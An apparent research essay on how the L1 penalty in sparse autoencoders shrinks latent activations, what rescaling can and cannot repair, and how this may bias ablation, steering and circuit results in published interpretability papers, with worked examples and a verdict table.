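| B | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution to the score | 29 | 18 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 25 |

Adding the constant and refitting both recover the magnitudes of A, B and C exactly because the directions are orthogonal. The learned scales recover only 3.1 of the missing 11 units, but this puts B just ahead of A again, at 9.9 against 9.6. Restoring the overall length leaves A ahead because it overestimates A and barely corrects B.

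None of the repairs restores D. Its activation is zero, so multiplying it does nothing, and the other two methods change only latents that are already active. Lowering the encoder's threshold would let D fire, but it would also let in interference from other features.

### What rescaling can't repair

D is missing because it is weak. Other latents fail to fire even when their feature is strong, as happens in absorption and with the causally inert latents in Bal's toy model, and rescaling can't correct these either.

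Noise in the encoder is a subtler problem. Suppose the encoder reports g + n, where n is random noise that averages zero. The scale that minimises the squared error is then

s = E[g²] / (E[g²] + E[n²]).

For a feature of strength 3 and noise with a variance of 1, the fitted scale is 0.9. It lowers an activation that was right on average, because this reduces the reconstruction error caused by the noise. This is the regression dilution described earlier. A fitted scale is therefore an estimate of the scale that gives the best reconstruction, which can differ from the scale that measures g most accurately.

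The dictionary's directions may also be wrong. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' scale-and-shift experiment on a one-layer model, correcting the L1 dictionary's magnitudes closed only a small part of the gap in quality between it and a gated dictionary. They conclude that gated training also learns better encoder and decoder directions.

The encoder's directions may matter more than the decoder's here. When a search for the best latents replaced each encoder, the best L1 dictionary performed almost as well as the best gated one. But that L1 dictionary was trained with about 99 active latents, so this doesn't show that a much sparser L1 dictionary has good decoder directions.

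Finally, refitting can't recover a concept that has no latent, because it doesn't change the decoder. In Bal's toy comparison, the L1 dictionary with about four active latents had a close decoder direction for 77% of the well-represented features, while the matching TopK dictionary had one for all of them. If we apply Bal's error reductions to the average errors reported for the same settings, the refitted L1 dictionary ends with an error of about 0.0013 and the refitted TopK dictionary with 0.0037. The two sets of figures may not come from the same runs, but the L1 dictionary seems to reconstruct better after refitting while still missing almost a quarter of the well-represented features.

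### Do better magnitudes improve interventions?

None of these three studies compared steering, ablation or circuits before and after correcting the magnitudes. Wright and Sharkey measured reconstruction and perplexity, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used similar measures, and Bal ran his interventions on dictionaries whose magnitudes he had not refitted.

If the output is linear and the error term is kept, scaling a latent by 1.5 should make both its measured ablation effect and its attribution score 1.5 times as large. The experimenter has to recompute the error term from the corrected reconstruction, or the same strength will be counted twice. The correction doesn't affect steering by a fixed amount along an unchanged direction. The larger ablation effects are more accurate if the scale has brought f closer to g, which only a toy model can show directly.

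Gurnee (2024), whose work Engels and colleagues discuss, provides some indirect evidence from L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 small. Replacing a residual-stream activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, in KL divergence, as a random change of the same size. Two further substitutions tested whether length was to blame:

- Giving the original vector the reconstruction's shorter length hardly changed the predictions.
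- Giving the reconstruction the original vector's length made the predictions slightly worse than leaving it short.

So the damage came from the direction of the reconstruction. Gurnee rules out shrinkage as the cause, but this test corrects only the overall length. Shrinkage also changes the direction, because weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. In the example with A to D, the dictionary has learned every direction perfectly, yet the reconstruction points about 8 degrees away from x, and restoring its length doesn't change that angle. A separate correction for each latent could still have helped.

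The comparison with random changes is also weaker than it first looked, because Engels and colleagues report that the difference disappeared in follow-up work with another baseline. This doesn't affect the two length substitutions, which need no random baseline.

Gurnee found a smaller gap and a larger role for length in dictionaries on attention outputs. That makes sense, because the model adds an attention output to a residual stream that hasn't shrunk, so normalization can't undo the lost length as easily as when the whole stream shrinks.

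*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) compares finished dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B before and after a different repair, which briefly trains them to match both the model's activations and its predictions. After this training, the ReLU dictionaries were better at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan but not the language spoken there. But they did worse on two tests that set latents to zero. TopK dictionaries showed smaller and roughly opposite changes, improving on the zeroing tests and getting worse at changing single attributes.

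Karvonen retrained the whole dictionary and kept the L1 penalty, adjusting it to hold the number of active latents steady, so the experiment doesn't test rescaling. The paper offers two explanations for why ReLU dictionaries changed more, shrinkage and worse reconstruction to begin with. Karvonen expects the lower error to help circuit analysis, but didn't test it.

Karvonen also found that a very small change to a TopK dictionary's weights captured over half of the improvement in the model's predictions. So an error can be simple and easy to correct even when L1 shrinkage didn't cause it.

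### L1 dictionaries on intervention tasks

The broadest comparison of L1 dictionaries with others is by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven types and scored them on eight measures. On Gemma 2 2B, the ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty came last on four of the measures that involve more than reconstruction:

| Measure | What it tests | L1 dictionaries |
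|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Zeroing latents to remove, for example, gender from a classifier for professions | Worse than all others |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Zeroing latents for one class without harming classifiers for the rest | Worse than all others |
| RAVEL | Swapping one attribute of an entity and leaving the others | Worse than all others |
| Absorption | Whether a general latent fails where a specific one fires | Worse than all others |
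| Unlearning | Clamping latents to negative values to remove knowledge | Comparable |
| Sparse probing | Predicting a concept from a single latent | Best overall, but only with more than 200 active latents |

L1 dictionaries do badly when the experimenter zeroes latents, and about as well as the other dictionaries when the experimenter chooses a negative value. This pattern is consistent with shrinkage, but leftover δ probably doesn't explain it. The descriptions suggest that the zeroing tests measure the dictionary's output without the error term, in which case zeroing a latent removes its whole contribution and leaves no δ behind. Shrinkage could still affect which latents the tests select and how strong the other features are.

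The dictionaries also differ in ways that correcting magnitudes wouldn't change. An L1 dictionary learns different directions, and its latents may fire accidentally more often. Its errors also do more harm to the model's predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that TopK dictionaries disturbed those predictions less than other dictionaries with the same squared error and the same number of active latents.

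Comparisons among the other dictionaries suggest that these differences matter a lot. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn broad and specific concepts in a hierarchy, reconstructed slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK but did better at removing spurious correlations and avoiding absorption. Gated dictionaries reconstructed better than p-anneal ones but had more absorption. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better results in practice. We therefore shouldn't attribute all of the L1 dictionaries' poor scores to shrinkage, or expect rescaling to fix them.

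### Checking your own result

For a result that depends on a few latents, the following checks cost little compared with training another dictionary.

1. Look up the training loss. If it doesn't penalize activation size, L1 shrinkage can't explain the result. If it does, find out whether the penalty levels off, since that mostly protects strong latents.

2. Run the encoder on examples where the concept is clearly present, and count how often the latent fires. Bal recommends this before any intervention, because it takes only one pass through the encoder. If the latent rarely fires, rescaling won't help.

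3. Average e · v_i over the tokens where latent i fires, and compare it with the latent's average activation. At the L1 optimum this average is δ, and after a successful refit it is about zero. A clearly positive value fits shrinkage, but a missing feature that points partly along v_i can produce one too. The bias γ gives a second check for the dictionary as a whole.

4. Fit a scale and a shift for each latent on separate text, with the encoder and the decoder directions frozen and no penalty. Then recompute the error term and repeat the ablation, attribution or ranking. For steering, set the coefficient as a fraction of the typical activation length instead of a multiple of the latent's maximum.

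5. If the conclusion changes, repeat the analysis with a TopK or JumpReLU dictionary trained on the same layer, because the correction may itself be wrong. If it doesn't change, weak features like D could still matter, so check how much of the effect remains in the error term.

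## Which published analyses are exposed

A reader who has only the paper, and not the dictionary behind it, can't refit any activations. But most papers give enough detail to answer four questions:

1. Does the training loss penalize the size of the activations, as L1 does?
2. Does the conclusion depend on magnitudes, or only on directions? "Adding this direction makes the model write Arabic" can be true whatever activation the dictionary reports. "This latent contributes more than that one" may depend on it.
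3. Did the experimenters keep the error term? If they dropped it, every feature was already too weak before they changed anything.
4. Did they compare the latent's activation with zero, or with its activation on another prompt where it also fires? Only the second comparison cancels some or all of the shortfall.

The answers usually indicate the likely direction of the error, but they can't establish that a published result is wrong. A distortion is "shown" only if someone has repeated the analysis with corrected activations or another dictionary and got a different result. It is "predicted but untested" if the answers imply an error that nobody has checked. A result is "little exposed" if it would probably stand even with substantially underestimated activations.

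### How few latents change an answer

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) asked how few latents they had to edit to change a model's answer. They trained L1 dictionaries on the residual streams of two Pythia models, then tested the larger one, Pythia-410M, on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model completes sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store ...", where the correct answer is "Bob".

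They also ran the model on a version of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and copied latent activations from that run into the original one, keeping the error term. They measured how much of the change was still missing by the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and those for the "Vanessa" sentence. Patching sparse latents reached a given divergence with fewer patches and smaller edits than patching principal components, which are orthogonal directions chosen to capture as much variance as possible.

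The L1 penalty makes these dictionaries underestimate activations, and a latent for a name would fire in only one of the two sentences, so its shortfall doesn't cancel. Suppose "Bob" has strength 5 in the first sentence, "Vanessa" has strength 5 in the second, and each latent's activation is 1 too low. Patching both latents leaves "Bob" at 1 and raises "Vanessa" only to 4. Even if the experimenter patches every latent, the activation still contains the first sentence's error term instead of the second's, so the model's predictions can't fully match those for the second sentence. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionaries with a larger penalty coefficient had a higher minimum divergence. They attribute this to less accurate reconstruction, which would include shrinkage along with everything else the dictionary misses.

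Shrinkage doesn't affect principal components, because a full set of them reproduces the activation exactly. It therefore put the sparse dictionaries at a disadvantage in this comparison, but they still performed better. More accurate activations would probably have widened the gap.

The number of latents is less certain. Suppose features A to D from the earlier example are present only in the second sentence, and the aim is to reproduce 80% of their combined effect of 29. With true strengths, patching B, A and D would be enough. With reported activations, patching all the latents would reproduce only 18, or 62%. D's latent never fires, so D can't be counted. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on a relatively small number of features, but its count could be too low, and nobody seems to have checked.

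It's also unclear how large the shortfall was. The coefficient for most of the interpretability tests was 0.00086, which gives a shortfall of about 0.0004 with the loss as printed. If the code averages the squared error over the entries, as Wright and Sharkey's loss does, the shortfall would be 0.22 in Pythia-70M and 0.44 in Pythia-410M. The larger values seem more likely, since the penalty in the printed loss would be too small to do much to keep latents at zero.

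Inspecting the weights could settle this. The encoder in these dictionaries uses the same unit-length directions as the decoder, so it can't rescale a feature. When a feature of strength g is present alone, its latent's activation is g + b, where b is the latent's bias. The paper notes that these biases are always negative in practice. The shortfall is therefore −b, though part of it may come from keeping out interference rather than from the penalty.

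When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent to study its effect on the output, they lowered the activation vector along the latent's direction just until the latent stopped firing, which leaves −b units along that direction. Ablating an apostrophe latent this way mainly lowered the score of a following "s", as in "let's". Removing more would presumably lower that score further, but the conclusion about what the latent does would be the same.

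They also traced a circuit, starting from a latent for text in parentheses. At each step, they ranked the latents in the previous layer by how much ablating them lowered the chosen latent. They used contexts where the chosen latent had at least half its maximum activation, so its threshold was unlikely to matter much. But the ranking of the earlier latents probably favours strong ones, for the same reason that A overtakes B.

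### Arabic script in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained L1 dictionaries on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model to find out whether latents respond to more specific things than neurons do. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires.

The loss in "Towards Monosemanticity" averages the squared error over the 512 entries of the activation vector and sums the penalty over the latents. The paper gives a penalty coefficient of 0.004 for its largest dictionary. The same coefficient applies to the 4,096-latent dictionary it studies most closely, because both belong to a series trained with a fixed coefficient. The one-feature formula then gives a shortfall of 0.004 × 512/2, or about 1.02. The Arabic latent is highly specific when its activation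 is above 5, and an activation of 5 would mean a true strength of about 6.

*Towards Monosemanticity* ablates latents in a one-layer model while keeping the error term. Ablating the Arabic latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Shrinkage lowers activations by about 1, and the model's output is nearly linear in them, so the measured effect of an ablation would be about 83% of the true effect at a recorded activation of 5, but only about half at 1. The paper also fixes the Arabic latent at its highest observed activation after a prompt that counts from 1 to 10, and reports that the text generated in such tests matched the proposed interpretation of the latent. In this test, shrinkage means only that the fixed value was about 1 lower than intended.

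Shrinkage should also have little effect on the correlations that *Towards Monosemanticity* uses as evidence that latents recur across models. The paper compares two one-layer models trained from different random seeds, matching each latent to the one in the other model's dictionary whose activations correlate best with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

One of Bricken and colleagues' headline numbers depends on magnitudes. When they replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. Shrinkage makes this figure too low as a measure of what the dictionary's directions could explain. Wright and Sharkey closed 15.6% of their perplexity gap by rescaling the latents. If rescaling closed the same share of the missing 21 points here, the figure would rise to about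 82%, though their result comes from another model and a slightly different measure. Bricken and colleagues consider such percentages overestimates, however, because removing the whole MLP layer may be an especially bad baseline.

When a latent doesn't fire, it is hard to tell whether shrinkage is the cause. The Arabic latent didn't fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", but a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places, so the dictionary had split the concept between them. A latent for DNA sequences sometimes doesn't fire on the first few letters of a sequence. The feature may be present there at a strength below 1.02, or the model may not yet represent the letters as DNA. Measuring the error term along the latent's direction at those tokens would help distinguish these explanations, since a weak feature should leave a positive component in that direction.

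### Attention outputs in GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary for each of the 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small, closely following the L1 training method from *Towards Monosemanticity*. Their training appendix doesn't list the penalty coefficient for these dictionaries, so the size of the activation shortfall is unknown.

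Kissane and colleagues also studied IOI, using sentences in which John's name appears twice, Mary's appears once, and the model should answer "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already identified the attention heads involved and found that some pass on a "positional signal" about the repeated name, but they had not determined what that signal consists of. Kissane and colleagues zeroed the latents of layer 5 one at a time, keeping the error term, and measured how much higher "Mary" still scored than "John". Three latents had a notable effect, and all three seemed to fire on repeated names that had earlier appeared before or after the word "and". This suggested that the signal is whether the repeated name had earlier come after "and".

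By the four questions, the list of three latents is exposed. The dictionary has an L1 penalty, the comparison is with zero, and any weaker latents would have lost a larger share of their effect. But the researchers didn't rest their conclusion on it. They took the original model, with no dictionary, and replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts:

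- Changing the names and adding filler text, while preserving the order around "and", kept 93% of the lead.
- Changing only "and" to "alongside" kept 43%.

Both percentages are relative to zeroing those outputs. Neither is calculated from latent activations, so shrinkage can't have produced the difference. Shrinkage could still have hidden other latents that contribute to the signal.

Several of the paper's other results don't use activations either. The researchers matched latents to attention heads by comparing the lengths of the parts of each decoder vector that correspond to different heads. They inspected the top ten latents for each of the 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

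The same method led to two heads that continue repeated text, 5.1 and 5.5. Head 5.1 seemed to need a longer match with the earlier text than head 5.5 did. Shortening the match in real examples confirmed this, as the score for continuing repeated text fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in head 5.1 but was still 0.43 in head 5.5.

Shrinkage could have mattered more in the later layers, where the researchers gave up on tracing a full circuit. Replacing an attention output with its reconstruction barely changed the correct name's lead in layers 1 to 6, but lowered it in layers 0, 7 and 8 and raised it in the last few layers. The researchers suspect that the late dictionaries lack latents for heads that reduce that lead.

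A constant shortfall could have the same effect if the opposing features are weaker than the supporting ones. For example, suppose one feature of strength 10 adds 10 to the lead and three features of strength 1.5 each subtract 1.5. The true lead is 5.5. If every feature is underestimated by 1, the supporting feature adds 9 and the opposing ones subtract only 1.5 in total, so the lead rises to 7.5. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

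### Verdicts on individual results

Some papers need more than one verdict, because their results depend on magnitudes to different degrees.

| Result | Dictionary | Operation | Likely bias | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues: fewer patches than principal components | L1 | Patching between prompts, error kept | Against the dictionary | Little exposed |
| Cunningham and colleagues: number of latents, parentheses circuit | L1 | Patching and ablation | Weak latents missing or ranked too low | Predicted but untested |
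| Bricken and colleagues: what single latents do | L1 | Ablation, error kept; fixing at the maximum | Effects too small | Little exposed |
| Bricken and colleagues: 79% of the MLP's benefit | L1 | Reconstruction, error dropped | Too low | Predicted but untested |
| Kissane and colleagues: role of "and" | L1 | Ablation, then tests without a dictionary | None in the final tests | Little exposed |
| Marks and colleagues: Pythia circuits | L1 | Activation times gradient, error kept | Strong latents ranked too high | Predicted but untested |
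| Marks and colleagues: Gemma circuits | JumpReLU | The same | None from L1 | Little exposed |
| Templeton and colleagues: steering Claude | L1 | Clamping, error kept | Multipliers slightly too high | Little exposed |
| Farrell and colleagues: zeroing fails to remove knowledge | Penalty not stated | Zero compared with negative values | Zeroing looks too weak | Little exposed |
| Gurnee: harmful reconstruction errors | L1 | Reconstruction, error dropped | Damage too large | Predicted but untested |
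| Dunefsky and colleagues: transcoder circuits | L1 | Activation times weight | Edges from weak latents too small | Predicted but untested |
| Ameisen and colleagues: attribution graphs | Tanh penalty | Activation times weight, error kept | Weak latents missing | Little exposed for strong latents, predicted for weak ones |
| Minder and colleagues: chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder | L1 | Comparing decoder lengths | Too many exclusive latents | Shown |
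| Lindsey and colleagues: exclusive latents in Claude | L1 | Comparing decoder lengths | Too many exclusive latents | Predicted but untested |

The analyses in the last two rows use the same method but get different verdicts because Minder and colleagues could test the labels in their own crosscoder, while no one outside Anthropic can repeat the test on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose activations aren't public. The problem appeared so consistently in other models that the original probably has it too, but the share of false labels could be quite different.

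According to the earlier estimates, a plausible shortfall in the activations is far too small to explain either Farrell and colleagues' result, whatever penalty they used, or the large steering multipliers in Claude.

The order of the latents in Marks and colleagues' Pythia circuits is doubtful, but their success in removing the gender signal from a classifier does not depend on every latent being in the right order.

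### Claims that depend on magnitudes

If an experimenter ablates one latent on one prompt and the output responds roughly linearly, shrinkage multiplies the measured effect by a number between zero and one. This can make a real effect look small or absent, but it can't reverse an effect or create one. Findings that a direction changes a behaviour are therefore fairly safe, especially if steering or a test that doesn't use the dictionary gives the same result.

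Averages over many prompts are more exposed. Guo and colleagues show that a latent's average ablation effect is the sum of a term proportional to its mean activation and a term from the covariance between its activation and its effect per unit of activation. The covariance term can be positive or negative, and it was the larger of the two for a substantial share of the latents they selected. Constant shrinkage lowers the mean activation but doesn't change the covariance as long as the latent stays active, so a small average effect can change sign.

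For example, suppose a feature has strength 1.5 on one prompt, where each unit raises the output by 3, and strength 5 on another, where each unit lowers it by 0.5. Its contributions are 4.5 and −2.5, which average 1. If the latent's activations are only 0.5 and 4, the contributions become 1.5 and −2, which average −0.25, so a feature that raises the output on average appears to lower it slightly. A claim that one latent matters most is therefore fragile even without a close rival, if that latent's effect varies a lot between prompts.

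For claims that some latents explain a given share of a behaviour, the bias depends on what the share is measured against. Shrinkage makes a share of the original model's output too low, as with the 79% above. A share of the latents' combined attribution leaves out the error term, so a few strong latents can seem to account for nearly all of the behaviour.

The claim that weak latents play no part is the most fragile, because a feature like D looks the same as one that is absent. An analysis that makes this claim and also reports a large error term hasn't ruled out a contribution from many weak features.

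Bal also warns about using L1 activations to set thresholds for detecting anomalies and to compare strength between inputs. A threshold may work well if it is set with the same dictionary used for monitoring, since the same bias affects the threshold and the activations compared with it. But a threshold of 2 copied from a TopK dictionary to an L1 dictionary with a shortfall of 1 would in practice require a strength of 3.

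### Is the concern overstated?

Shrinkage has probably done little harm to the published literature. People who steer models usually try several coefficients and keep the one that works, which compensates for an activation scale that is too low. People who draw circuits usually test them by intervention. Many dictionaries since 2024 don't use a plain L1 penalty. For example, *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) uses the JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

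I think the best reason for calm is that, in most of the results above, the errors bias the evidence against the researchers' own conclusions. Ablation effects come out too small, the share of the model explained is too low, and sparse dictionaries look worse than they should next to principal components. Clear effects found despite these errors are usually larger than reported.

Tuning the activation can compensate for an underestimate in steering, but nobody tunes it in ablation or attribution. Interventions that use the same reported activations as the attribution graph are a weaker check than they seem. The experiments with "and" and "alongside" are more convincing because they change the prompt and don't use the dictionary.

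L1 dictionaries also haven't disappeared. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty as the leading technique for finding features, though this comes from one paper's background section, not a survey of practice. People keep using older dictionaries as long as they can download them, and Kissane and colleagues released the weights of theirs along with a tool for browsing the latents.

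Avoiding L1 doesn't solve the problem of weak features either. In the Gemma Scope dictionary that *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* examines, latent thresholds range from 1.12 to 9.86. Such a dictionary can measure A and B accurately and still miss D, so a claim that weak latents play no part needs checking there too.

The direction of the error is not reassuring for claims about absence, rankings or differences between models, because there it can support the researcher's conclusion. For example, it can make a circuit look simpler than it is, or make a chat model seem to have more features of its own than it does. The one distortion that researchers have clearly shown, in crosscoders, is of this kind.

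### Repeating a result with another dictionary

Few researchers have repeated an L1-based analysis in a way that could reveal shrinkage. The comparison between L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders comes closest to a controlled test, because both were trained on the same layer of the same models and had a similar number of active latents.

The IOI finding has been partly checked. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes applying a correction much like Wright and Sharkey's after removing some latents from the dictionaries. Kissane and colleagues report that this parallel work also found latents related to "and" in the IOI task, so the finding appears with both uncorrected and corrected activations. However, the two studies differ in other ways, and the agreement is about which latents exist, not how much each contributes.

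Neel Nanda summarises his replication of *Towards Monosemanticity* in a comment published with the paper. He trained a sparse autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable, which supports the claim that the method finds meaningful directions. But a replication that follows the original training method would also underestimate activations, so it can't show whether their magnitudes are right.

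*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) offers a way to run a sharper test. It compares sparse autoencoders on IOI with dictionaries that the researchers build from known properties of each prompt, such as the names. These supervised dictionaries use fixed coefficients, so there is no activation for a penalty to lower. One of its scores measures what happens when the experimenter subtracts a dictionary's reconstruction from the model's activation:

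1 − |M − I| / |M − C|,

where C is the normal lead of the right name, I is the lead after the subtraction, and M is the lead after replacing the activation with its average. The score is 1 if subtracting the reconstruction does as much damage as replacing the whole activation.

Features A to D show how this could detect shrinkage. Let C be 29 and M be 0. Subtracting the L1 reconstruction leaves 11 units in the error term, for a score of 0.62. A refit that corrects features A, B and C leaves only feature D's 4 units and raises the score to 0.86. Running the same comparison on the GPT-2 dictionaries, before and after correcting their activations, would show how much of the late-layer trouble comes from shrinkage.
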